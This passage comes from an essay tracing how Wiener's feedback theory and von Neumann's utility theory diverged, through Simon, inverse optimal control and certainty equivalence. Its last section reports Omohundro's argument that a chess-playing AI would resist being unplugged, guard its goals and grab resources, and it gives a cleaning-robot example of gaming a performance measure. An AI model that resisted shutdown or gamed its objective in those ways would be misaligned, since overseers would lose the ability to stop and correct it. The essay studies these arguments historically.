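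The net violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's first axiom without any fault in its feedback, since each loop can still pursue its own goal. McCulloch said that a net wired at random would violate the axiom half the time. (If each of the three links is equally likely to run in either direction, the figure is a quarter, because two of the eight arrangements are circular.) He mentions no reply from von Neumann or Savage. He recalled that the members were by then so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of the conference.

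### Wiener on the theory of games

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener called von Neumann and Morgenstern's book very important and described its methods as "closely related to, although distinct from" his own subject. His chapter on society shows how different he thought the two were.

In the chapter, Wiener attacked the belief that free competition is homeostatic, which he thought had become an official article of faith in the United States. According to this belief, if everybody buys as cheaply and sells as dearly as they can, prices will settle down and the public will benefit. Wiener replied that a market is a game, and that according to the theory of games, games with three or more players are usually extremely indeterminate and unstable. Players have to form coalitions, and the coalitions end in betrayal. If the players tire and agree to live in peace, the biggest reward goes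 to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. He concluded that "there is no homeostasis whatever" and blamed this instability for booms and slumps, revolutions and wars.

In a simple case of what he had in mind, three people must divide $60, and any two can impose a division on the third. Ann and Bob agree to take $30 each. Carl, who gets nothing, offers Ann $40 if she will leave him $20. Both gain, so Ann deserts Bob, who can then offer Carl $30. No division is safe, because somebody always has some of the money, and the other two can take it and share it.

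Von Neumann and Morgenstern had analysed an equivalent game and were less pessimistic. They pointed to the three divisions in which two partners take half each. Carl's offer of $40 may tempt Ann, but she can see that Bob would then win Carl over with $30 and leave her with nothing. If everyone expects partners to share equally, this threat can hold a partnership together. The theory doesn't predict which two people will be partners, and it allows other standards of sharing, but this indeterminacy, which Wiener correctly identified, doesn't prove his conclusion that no arrangement can last.

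He also moved too quickly from games to markets. Suppose two sellers each have a horse and three buyers would each pay up to $60. At any lower price, the buyer left without a horse can offer a little more. At $60, no group of traders can do better by dealing among themselves, so they have nothing to gain from a betrayal. In 1963 the economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general result of this kind for markets with very many traders.

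But the horse market doesn't show homeostasis either, because the calculation gives only a price from which nobody wants to move and doesn't show how the market would return to it after a disturbance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had stressed that their theory was static. Wiener would have done better to use his own theory of feedback. Farmers who plant according to last year's price resemble the ship's controller that registers each error one step late, and their harvests can swing between glut and shortage even if nobody betrays anyone.

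Wiener also objected to von Neumann's picture of the player as completely intelligent and completely ruthless, which he called an abstraction and a perversion of the facts. He argued that clever, unprincipled people seldom play only against each other, because fools are more profitable. The fool doesn't look after his own interests as the theory requires, and to advertisers and politicians he is about as predictable as a rat in a maze. Most people are fairly intelligent about what comes to their direct attention and fairly generous about suffering they can see, so they are neither fools nor knaves. In a small country community, somebody who keeps taking advantage of the neighbours faces their disapproval and eventually has to leave. Wiener considered this a real case of social homeostasis. He thought it broke down in large communities, where the rich can buy privacy and control the newspapers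 and the radio.

In the 1961 edition Wiener added that the perfect player can be a poor guide even in war, because a commander who assumes that the enemy will always find the best reply will act very cautiously and may never win decisively. Nelson took risks against the French and their allies because he knew from their record what they were incapable of. The gun predictor Wiener had worked on likewise used past flights to forecast the next one. This method works until the enemy learns about it. A pilot who knew how the predictor weighted his last ten seconds of flight could turn at the worst moment for the gunners, and he and the gunners would then be in the position of Holmes and Moriarty.

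The same chapter of 1948 ends with a note on whether one could build a machine to play chess, and here Wiener sided with von Neumann. The machine would examine all its own legal moves and all the opponent's replies, two or three moves ahead. It would value each resulting position, with checkmate at the top, being checkmated at the bottom, and captures and checks in between, roughly as good players would rate them. It would then judge each move by the worst position the opponent's replies could lead to. Suppose one move allows replies worth 5, 3 and −2 to the machine, and another allows replies worth 1, 2 and 1. The machine plays the second because its worst result is better, although the first has the higher average. When looking further ahead, it takes the lowest value wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever it moves itself.

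Wiener expected such a machine to beat careless players, lose to good ones, and perhaps play as well as the vast majority of people. In chess, it is reasonable to assume that your opponent wants you to lose and can see the whole board, though the same assumption may not suit shopkeepers.

By 1961 Wiener could describe a checkers (draughts) program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that also corrected its own valuations. It chose the move with the highest weighted total of features such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and went back over its recorded games, adjusting the weights to fit a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After ten to twenty hours it could beat Samuel. Both 1940s accounts fit this program, since it maximises a number when it moves and reduces an error when it learns. Wiener had also discussed it in his 1960 warning about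 machines.

### The letter about the fire hose

On 29 November 1946, eight months after the first Macy conference, von Neumann wrote Wiener a long letter about his doubts over the theory of the brain that McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published in 1943. These doubts had troubled him for most of the year, and he had shown the letter to Pitts before sending it. In the theory, a neuron either fires or doesn't, depending on which other neurons fired a moment before. As Kay explains, a net of such neurons, given a tape to write on, can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any exactly stated procedure.

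Von Neumann thought this result left them worse off than before, because if some net can produce any behaviour that anyone can describe exactly, then a net that behaves like a brain is weak evidence about how the brain works. The alternative was to examine the brain itself, but neurologists' tools were far too coarse. Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, quotes von Neumann comparing the task to trying to understand the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, with "no methods of intervention more delicate than playing with a fire hose".

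Von Neumann thought that studying simpler animals would not help much. An ant has fewer neurons, but its chemical signals are harder to get at, and people know less about how an ant goes wrong and can't ask it. He also thought a single cell was too complicated to be a basic unit, because it can reproduce itself. He proposed that he and Wiener turn to viruses, and try to understand one as an engineer understands a machine from a detailed drawing that shows every nut and bolt. He guessed that a locomotive has tens of thousands of parts, and thought a problem of this size might not be beyond human endurance.

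Malapi-Nelson reads the letter as a direct attack on the 1943 essay, which had recommended studying only what goes into an object and what comes out. That reading is fair, and the earlier argument about the German box was much the same. But the letter didn't attack feedback or propose utility as a replacement. Although von Neumann wanted an account of internal mechanisms in biology, his own theory of utility in economics leaves them out as completely as anything in Wiener.

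Nobody knows how Wiener replied to von Neumann's letter. The two men were probably due to meet in December, and people noticed afterwards that they had grown distant. Malapi-Nelson suspects that the letter had something to do with it, but admits that other things were happening. That same month, Wiener wrote a letter refusing to share his work with the military, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published it in 1947. Von Neumann was advising the Navy and the Air Force and becoming more involved with the Atomic Energy Commission. Because the disagreements over method and weapons arose within the same few weeks, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the distance between them.

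Von Neumann tried for a while to turn the conferences towards his new interest. He arranged for the biophysicist Max Delbrück, who worked on the viruses that infect bacteria, to attend the fifth, in 1948. The first day was mostly about language, and Delbrück never came back. He later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". In 1949 von Neumann stayed away but sent a message that the brain had too few neurons to account for what people can do. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the discussion ended when Pitts showed that von Neumann's calculation was wrong.

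### Ashby's reception in 1952

The argument about looking inside a system came up again when Ashby presented the homeostat on 20 March 1952, as Malapi-Nelson recounts from the published proceedings. Wiener had by then broken with McCulloch and left the group. Ashby claimed that an animal trying to stay alive has the same problem as a ship's engineer who has to keep a row of gauge needles within their limits.

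Julian Bigelow was the most persistent critic. Ashby had said that an animal's environment often divides into parts that are separate for a time, and Bigelow answered that nothing in the real world was so independent. He thought the homeostat might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that the homeostat's random switching resembled the way lower animals search. When Henry Quastler, a radiologist, suggested that animals must have other ways of finding favourable conditions, Ashby said he didn't know of any.

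They then argued about learning. Bigelow asked why finding a solution should mean that the homeostat had learned anything. The zoologist J. Z. Young said that a system that has learned has different properties from those it had before, and that the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after learning something, and when Bigelow said yes, Ashby replied that the homeostat behaves differently too.

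Malapi-Nelson points out that Ashby was applying the 1943 essay's own principles to Bigelow, who had helped to define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Bigelow may look inconsistent as a result, but that doesn't make Ashby right. A thermostat also behaves differently after somebody turns the dial, and nobody would say that it has learned. Whether a change counts as learning depends on what produced it and whether it helps next time. The homeostat usually loses its first adaptation when it makes a second, so Young's objection was stronger than Ashby allowed in his answer.

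### Why they stayed apart

The historian Steve Heims paired the two men in *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980) and emphasized their opposite responses to the bomb and to military power. Those differences help explain why they stopped working together, but less about why their theories stayed separate. Other people could have combined the theories, and some of them had no quarrel with either man. Heims's later book, *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), follows the Macy conferences and the social scientists who attended them. Anthropologists, sociologists and many psychologists took part, but the people most interested in utility were elsewhere, which may partly explain why the theories were not combined.

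Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, doubts that the two groups were so far apart. In *Machine Dreams* (2002) he argues that American economists after the war worked alongside cybernetics, computing and military research, especially at the Cowles Commission in Chicago and at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, but absorbed only part of what they found there. They adopted von Neumann's axioms and style of proof but left out the computer, and with it the question of what an agent can actually calculate, which had come to interest von Neumann himself. Mirowski thinks they should have followed him and studied markets as automata.

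The Macy record supports part of this. Von Neumann was more occupied with automata than with utility after 1946, and economists ignored McCulloch's circular net. But "incompletely" suggests that there was one body of thought to absorb. Ronald Kline disputes this in *Where Are the Cyborgs in Cybernetics?* (2009), criticising histories that treat cybernetics as a single discipline or put the fusion of humans and machines at its centre. He found that few cyberneticians worked on such fusions, and that they disagreed about what their field was. His book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) shows researchers in different fields adapting cybernetics and information theory to their own purposes. Robert Leonard's history of game theory (2010) also counts against Mirowski, because it traces von Neumann's ideas to chess and to the politics of Central Europe between the wars, before cybernetics existed.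 Mirowski is persuasive about what economists neglected after 1945, but less so if he means that utility theory and feedback were ever parts of one science.

The two accounts stayed separate largely because they addressed different problems. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* recounts that Wiener liked to distinguish two devils. One plays poker against us and will bluff. The other plays a difficult game but is stupid, and does not change its methods to defeat us. A cold night is an opponent of the second kind, and a controller can deal with it by measuring the error and correcting it. Moriarty is an opponent of the first kind. Against him we need a theory of what he will do once he has guessed what we will do, and the size of the last error is little help.

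The mathematics also differed in how much data it needed. Wiener's methods needed long records. A tracked aeroplane gives a new reading every second, but a century of ten-year business cycles gives only ten. Wiener warned friends who hoped to cure society with his methods that the runs of social statistics were too short, and that investigating the stock market was likely to upset it. An economist could apply Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a single choice between gambles, without any historical data, and the theorem fitted easily into economics, which already described people as maximising something.

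Funding explains less of the difference between game theory and cybernetics than one might expect, because cybernetics, Wiener aside, had much the same patrons as game theory. The armed forces were interested in game theory, and Wiener refused to work for them, but McCulloch didn't. Kay describes the military projects of McCulloch's laboratory and his close relations with the Army, Navy and Air Force.

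University departments probably mattered more. Economics and statistics departments could appoint people to teach utility and examine students in it. Feedback belonged to electrical engineering and physiology, and cybernetics, the larger subject Wiener had named, had a conference that met twice a year, then once a year, and last met in 1953. A young economist had little professional reason to learn about servomechanisms. Herbert Simon, a political scientist, was unusual in learning about them.

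## When a controller can be rewritten as a utility maximiser

Simon learned about servomechanisms to study factories. He taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology's new business school, which received a grant from the US Air Force and the Bureau of the Budget in 1949 to find out how firms adjust production when demand changes. Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute* that Simon and Charles Holt, an engineer turned economist, took their mathematics from the wartime literature on servomechanisms. A factory keeps a stock of finished goods, which runs down when customers buy more than expected. The manager can treat the shortfall as an error and raise production to reduce it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold.

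Simon (1952), in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, worked this out for a single product. The engineers' methods could show whether a rule for adjusting production was stable, but a stable rule may still be expensive, so Simon added a cost for comparing rules or finding the best one. He also asked what cost would make the best rule one that the engineers' methods could handle, and concluded that it had to be quadratic, like Wiener's mean-square error. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so he had started with a kind of feedback controller and found the kind of utility it maximises.

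Simon still thought of utility maximisation and feedback control as different kinds of behaviour. In 1955 he and his colleague William Cooper called the economists' ideal "rational", because it picks the best response to a predicted future, and the servomechanism "adaptive", because it "seeks to assure adjustment to the future whatever it may be". But some controllers fit both descriptions, and mathematical work over the next few years showed which ones do.

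### Working back from the last move

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person compares all the options at one moment. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. In the early 1950s Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, developed a method for such problems, which he called *dynamic programming*. Whatever the first decision is, the later ones should be the best possible in the situation it creates. So one works out the best last decision for every situation, then the best second-to-last decision, and so on back to the present. The result is a feedback rule, which gives an action for each situation.

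The ship from the earlier example shows how this works. It is *x* degrees off course, and at each step the helmsman makes a correction *u*, so the next error is

*x*′ = *x* + *u*.

A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step, and so far there has been no reason to use a smaller one. But turning hard slows the ship down, so we can give each step a penalty of *x*² + *r*·*u*², where *r* is the weight on effort relative to error. We start with *r* = 1.

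Suppose there is one correction left, and the final error also adds its square to the total. The helmsman can't change the present error, so he minimises *u*² + (*x* + *u*)². His best correction is half the error. If the ship is 10 degrees off, the total is 100 + 25 + 25 = 150, or 1.5*x*². With two corrections left, he minimises *u*² + 1.5(*x* + *u*)², because 1.5 times the square of the next error is the smallest total from then on. The best correction is now 60% of the error. Continuing backwards gives this table.

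| Corrections left | Best correction | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500*x* | 1.500*x*² |
| 2 | −0.600*x* | 1.600*x*² |
| 3 | −0.615*x* | 1.615*x*² |
| 4 | −0.618*x* | 1.618*x*² |

The numbers settle down quickly, so on a long voyage the helmsman can use the same rule at every step. To find it directly, call the lowest total cost *Px*². On an endless voyage *P* is the same before and after each step, so for the best *u*

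*Px*² = *x*² + *ru*² + *P*(*x* + *u*)².

Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero gives *u* = −*Kx*, with *K* = *P*/(*r* + *P*). Substituting this into the equation gives *P*² − *P* − *r* = 0. When *r* is 1, *P* is 1.618 and *K* is 0.618. Each step leaves 38% of the error, so an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 3.8, then 1.5, then 0.6. The total cost is 162, compared with 200 for removing the error all at once.

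Minimising the cost function produces an ordinary feedback controller. Once the designer has calculated the gain, 0.618, the ship needs only that number and a compass. It doesn't have to store the cost function or compare possible futures.

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman solved the problem for systems with many variables. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) explain in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that earlier engineers had described a system mainly by how it turns inputs into outputs. Kalman focused instead on its *state*, a set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines everything the system will do. For a moving cart, the state is its position and velocity. In Kalman's version, *P* becomes a table of numbers that a computer can calculate in advance. The best action is again a fixed combination of the state variables, at least when the task has no end time. The Apollo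 Moon programme soon used these methods.

Kalman wrote that the problem went back "to Wiener and Hall at about 1943", the year the essay on purposive behaviour appeared. The Kalman filter estimates a system's state from noisy measurements by minimising the expected squared error, as Wiener's predictor had done for aeroplanes. Kalman and Bucy (1961) described a duality between filtering and control, which lets engineers apply results on optimal controllers to Wiener's filtering problem.

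### Reading the cost off the controller

Now suppose that somebody finds the ship's controller without its designer's notes, and wants to know which cost it minimises. The equation for *P* can be rewritten as *r* + *P* = *P*², so *K* = *P*/*P*² = 1/*P*. Substituting 1/*K* for *P* gives

*r* = (1 − *K*)/*K*².

The table applies this to five gains, starting from an error of 10 degrees.

| Gain | Error after one step | Total cost if *r* = 1 | Value of *r* implied by the gain |
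|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 214 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 167 | 2 |
| 0.618 | 3.8 | 162 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −5 | 433 | −0.22 |

A gain of 0.3 corrects the error slowly, but it is optimal for a ship on which effort carries a heavy penalty. A gain of 1.5 also removes the error, which goes from 10 degrees to −5, 2.5 and −1.25, but it is optimal only if the penalty is negative, which means the helmsman is rewarded for turning the wheel. No positive penalty would work, because a gain of 0.5 would have left an error of 5 degrees instead of −5, with a correction of 5 degrees instead of 15. The two errors are equally bad from then on, so the extra effort achieves nothing.

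Even with a negative weight on effort, a gain of 1.5 minimises the total cost only if the error is also required to vanish eventually. Without that requirement, a helmsman rewarded by 0.22 times the square of his effort could use a gain of 3, which doubles the size of the error at every step. The growing rewards for effort would outweigh the growing penalties for error, and the total cost would fall without limit.

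These inferences depend on knowing how the ship responds, and a controller can look perverse because the observer has the wrong model of the ship. If the rudder has only half the effect the observer thinks it has, the gain of 1.5 removes three quarters of the error without overshooting, and it is optimal for a positive penalty on rudder use of about 0.11.

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the general problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. He considered systems with fixed linear dynamics, a single control and a fully measurable state, and quadratic costs with constant coefficients. His main result is that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when the size of its *return difference* is at least one at every frequency. To find the return difference, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a signal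 that oscillates at a given frequency, and subtracts the signal that comes back from the one sent in. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at that frequency by one divided by the size of the return difference. A stable controller therefore minimises some cost of Kalman's kind if its feedback never amplifies the effect of a steady oscillating disturbance.

A cart on a track illustrates Kalman's test. The controller accelerates the cart towards a mark at a rate equal to its distance from the mark, and brakes it at a rate equal to *c* times its velocity, with distance in metres and time in seconds. Suppose the cart starts at rest 10 metres away. If *c* is 1, it runs 1.6 metres past the mark before it turns back and settles. This controller is stable, but it fails the test because a force that pushes the cart back and forth about every four and a half seconds swings it about 15% more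 widely than it would with the controller switched off. If *c* is 1.5, the cart overshoots by only 0.3 metres, and the controller passes because it doesn't widen the swing at any frequency of pushing. The dividing line is at *c* = √2, where the overshoot is about 4%.

Kalman's test applies to controllers that act continuously. If the helmsman corrected the course continuously in proportion to the error, the ship would never overshoot, and every positive gain would be optimal for some positive penalty on corrections. With a gain of 1.5, the ship overshoots only because the helmsman can't change the correction partway through a step. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* therefore gives a separate criterion for systems that move in steps.

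More controllers also become optimal if the cost may include a product of the state and the control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that, with such a term allowed, every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is (*u* + 1.5*x*)², which multiplies out to *u*² + 3*xu* + 2.25*x*². It is zero when the helmsman follows the rule and positive otherwise, so the rule is optimal by construction. This is a simple illustration of the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

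Different costs can also lead to the same rule. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives the conditions under which two costs do. Both *x*² + *u*² and (*u* + 0.618*x*)² lead to a gain of 0.618, so nobody can tell them apart by watching the ship in its usual condition. But if damage halves the effect of the rudder, a helmsman who knows about the damage and minimises the first cost will raise the gain to 0.78. One who minimises the second will keep it at 0.618, as will a machine with its gain fixed at that value.

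### Planning for the average

So far the sea has been calm. Suppose waves add a random push *w* at each step, so that *x*′ = *x* + *u* + *w*. If *w* averages zero and has variance *σ*², the expected cost of everything after the present step becomes

*P*(*x* + *u*)² + *Pσ*²,

apart from costs that later waves will add whatever the helmsman does now. The new term doesn't contain *u*, so the best correction is still −0.618*x*. The waves add an average of 1.618*σ*² to the cost of each step, and no rule can avoid it.

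If the waves don't average zero, the best correction depends only on their average. Suppose the expected push from a current is 2 degrees on the coming step and zero afterwards. The best correction is then −0.618(*x* + 2), whether the push is certain to be 2 degrees or equally likely to be 0 or 4.

In 1956 Simon proved a general version of this result and called it *certainty equivalence*. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil obtained a similar one. Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* describes the method as finding the best plan as if the future were known, then replacing the unknown future values with the best forecasts. This explains how a controller with no information about probabilities can still maximise expected utility, since the probabilities don't change the best action when the disturbances average zero.

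The result depends on quadratic costs. Suppose customers are equally likely to want no loaves or ten, and a baker loses $1 on each unsold loaf and $3 on each loaf that a customer wants but can't buy. Baking five loaves, the average demand, costs $10 on average, while baking ten costs only $5. If the cost were the square of the difference between the loaves baked and the loaves wanted, baking five would be best.

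It also depends on linear dynamics, in which the disturbance adds to the movement. If the rudder is erratic, so that each correction has either half or one and a half times its intended effect, the uncertainty grows with the correction. A helmsman who has one correction left and cares only about the squared error should then aim to correct 80% of the error, whereas planning for the average effect, which is as intended, would mean correcting all of it. *Certainty equivalence* gives a case with only two possible actions in which planning for the average leads to almost three times the loss of the better action.

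Simon wanted the theorem for a paint factory. With money from the US Navy, he, Holt and the economists Franco Modigliani and John Muth studied a plant near Pittsburgh that regularly made about 1,500 items. Every month the plant had to decide how much paint to produce and how many people to employ, without knowing future sales. The team could not obtain the full probabilities of future demand, and in 1955 Carnegie had no working electronic computer. With quadratic costs, they needed only a forecast of average sales, and the best decisions were linear combinations of a few known quantities.

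Klein reports that the team could calculate the constants in the rule in three hours on a desk calculator, after which each month's decision took five minutes. They compared the rule with six years of the factory's records and concluded that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Estimating the costs at double or half their true level raised the eventual bill by only 11%. This tolerance for error matters more for the factory than exact optimality does, since nobody there knew the true costs and the team had chosen squared cost terms largely because they made the sums easy.

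### Good enough

Simon's interest in the limits of calculation went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalled two city officials who ran the playgrounds together and couldn't agree how to divide the money between maintenance and supervised play. According to his economics books, they should have spent on each until the last dollar did equal good in both, but they had no way to measure this. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

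The standard theory requires a person to put a value on every possible outcome, rank them all, and often know their probabilities as well. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do these calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested instead that a person has an *aspiration level*, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. He called this *satisficing*. For example, somebody selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much.

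The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search that has gone on too long tends to end. Ashby's homeostat also stops at the first arrangement that passes its test, but the limits it tests against are fixed.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried. Satisficing also avoids some comparisons. A person choosing a job can set one minimum for the salary and another for the climate, without deciding how many dollars a sunny day is worth. The person then takes the first job that meets both minimums, or lowers one or looks further if no job does.

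A satisficer can nevertheless behave exactly like a maximiser. Suppose the house must sell within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $17,000 or $19,000. A seller who waits until the third day will get $16,000 on average. To maximise the expected price, the seller should therefore accept anything above $16,000 on the second day. A seller who reaches the second day will then get (16,000 + 17,000 + 19,000)/3, or about $17,333, on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $19,000. This backward calculation is Bellman's method again. To a neighbour who sees the seller turn down $17,000 on the first day and accept it on the second, the seller seems to have an aspiration level that drops after a disappointing day.

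Simon gave the general version of this calculation in an appendix. He saw that one can treat search as a maximising problem, and the economist George Stigler later did so independently. In Stigler's model, people search until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon objected that a seller who calculates this way needs to know the probabilities of all future offers. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust. The two sellers may behave alike for years, but if a large employer announces a move to the town, the calculating seller can raise the acceptance price before the next offer arrives, while the other may sell at the old price.

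The factory rule and the house seller's aspiration level were both ways to make decisions with limited information and computing power. In his lecture, Simon said that one can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. The paint factory's rule took the first approach. It was optimal if costs were quadratic, but Simon claimed only that it was satisfactory for the real factory.

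### One thermostat, two descriptions

A thermostat also maximises a utility in a simplified world. The thermostat in the earlier example of a good regulator turns the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and the room warms or cools by one degree per step. Let the utility of each step be minus the square of the room's distance from 20 °C. At 19, turning the furnace on brings the room to 20, while turning it off would bring it to 18. At 21, turning it off brings the room to 20, while turning it on would bring it to 22. At 20, both choices leave the room one degree off, so they are equally good. The room is one degree off at every other step, so the average utility is −0.5 per step, and no controller could do better with this furnace.

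So the thermostat can also be described as a utility maximiser, as long as the room behaves this way. Describing it like this doesn't change what the furnace does at any temperature. It also provides a number for comparing this thermostat with other controllers, which the error signal does not.

Rewriting a controller as a utility maximiser doesn't preserve its mechanism. The thermostat contains a thermometer and a switch, but no utility function, and it doesn't calculate squares or compare a room at 20 °C with one at 18 °C. Simon distinguished theories of how to decide from theories of what to decide, and a utility function recovered from behaviour belongs to the second kind. The same actions could come from a switch, a printed table or a computer running Bellman's method.

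The difference shows when the house changes. Suppose the householder installs heavier radiators, so that the room responds to the furnace one step late. The thermostat still switches at 19 and 21, but the room now keeps warming after the furnace goes off and keeps cooling after it comes on. Its temperature runs through 20, 21, 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 and 19, then repeats. The average cost triples to 1.5 per step. A controller designed to minimise the same cost with the new radiators would have switched earlier and could have kept the average at 0.5.

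This gives a designer good reason to write down the cost function, because the old switching points suit only the old radiators, but the same cost function can be used to calculate switching points for the new radiators. An observer who has only watched the thermostat has reason to be cautious, because the cost function that fitted every step of its behaviour last winter gives the wrong prediction this winter. The observer can find another cost function that fits the new pattern, but only after seeing the room swing between 18 and 22 °C.

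## How the utility maximiser became the usual picture of dangerous AI

A cost function is useful to a designer only if it measures what the designer wants. Wiener had learned this from his gun predictor, which he tuned to reduce squared error although the army wanted hits. In 1960 he turned this lesson into a general warning about machines. Half a century later, others restated the warning in von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms and added a claim Wiener had not made, that a machine with the wrong purpose will resist people who try to stop it.

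### The owner of the bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills up with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might likewise lose the country while winning on points, if the rules for victory left out something its people cared about. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

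Wiener concluded that people had better check whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People usually quote this without the condition that begins the sentence, which limits the warning to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in before they finish. He described human action as feedback, and pointed out that the power to stop a machine is no help to someone who doesn't know when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because the brain gets no signals about where the legs are. A factory owner who makes the right correction six months late is in a similar position.

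The factory, though, goes on making bottles because nobody has told it to stop, not because anything in it opposes the owner. Wiener did worry that machines might come to dominate people, as a clever Greek slave might have dominated a dull Roman master, and he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence don't go together. But the danger he explained in detail came from machines' speed and the difficulty of knowing what a learning machine has learned. He also thought that von Neumann's theory of games did not describe real game-playing machines, since no machine could work out a game like checkers to the end.

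### From purposes to performance measures

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave AI students a different vocabulary in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995. They defined a rational agent as one that chooses whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in. This is close to an expected-utility maximiser, except that the designer chooses the performance measure first and then builds a machine to fit it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences a person already had.

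The designer can therefore choose the wrong number. A cleaning robot that scores a point for each gram of dirt it picks up can score without limit by emptying its bag on the carpet and starting again. The course slides *Intelligent Agents* give the usual advice to measure the change you want in the environment, not how you think the agent should bring it about. The slides quote Wiener's warning just above this advice. Students now meet the warning as a tip about performance measures, without the condition about machines too fast to interrupt.

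Russell later called this approach the "standard model" of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he extended it to control theorists, who minimise cost functions, and to economists, who maximise utility, and he said that thermostats can be called agents. This makes the two 1940s accounts look like one, because it classifies a machine by how well its actions serve an objective, regardless of whether it looks ahead or only corrects errors. The difference matters for AI safety because only a machine that looks ahead can foresee being switched off.

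### A chess robot and its plug

Such foresight is central to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. He presented the argument that March at a conference in Memphis, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess.

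Suppose the robot values only winning chess games, and expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. If someone tries to unplug it and it does nothing, it wins no more games. If it has even a 5% chance of stopping them, trying is worth 50 wins on average. The robot would resist because it can't win games while it is off, and it needs no fear of death or dislike of people to do so. Omohundro later condensed the point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

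Omohundro derived other tendencies in the same way. More computers, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, so the robot would try to get them regardless of whom it hurt. It would also guard its utility function, because a future version of itself that preferred checkers would win fewer games of chess. He allowed some exceptions to this. For instance, an agent might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its utility function and letting its enemies know, since the threat would deter them.

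Ordinary chess programs do none of this, however well they play. The chess machine that Wiener sketched in 1948 gave values only to positions on the board, so it could not assign a value to being unplugged. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that values outcomes in its physical surroundings and can predict how its actions will affect them. He assumed this when he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world.

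The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas the names that most people now use. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The standard illustration is a machine that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised "the control problem" as a name for the question of how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves. This is a different subject from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measurement and correction.

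How many goals share these intermediate goals is partly a mathematical question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's basic desires are picked at random and asked which choices rationality then favours. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Omohundro and Bostrom had said, towards preserving one's present desires. Such a bias makes a choice more likely across the whole range of possible desires, but it doesn't settle what an agent with particular desires will do.

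### Three units poorer

Omohundro also gave a reason to expect that advanced machines would be utility maximisers, however their designers built them. He told the Memphis audience that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it can lose resources for nothing in return. Arguments of this form are now called coherence arguments, and the simplest uses a *money pump*.

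Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as the animal with McCulloch's circular net of neurons did. It has A and ten units of money, and it will pay one unit to swap its item for one it prefers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | A | 10 |
| C for A, plus one unit | It prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| B for C, plus one unit | It prefers B to C | B | 8 |
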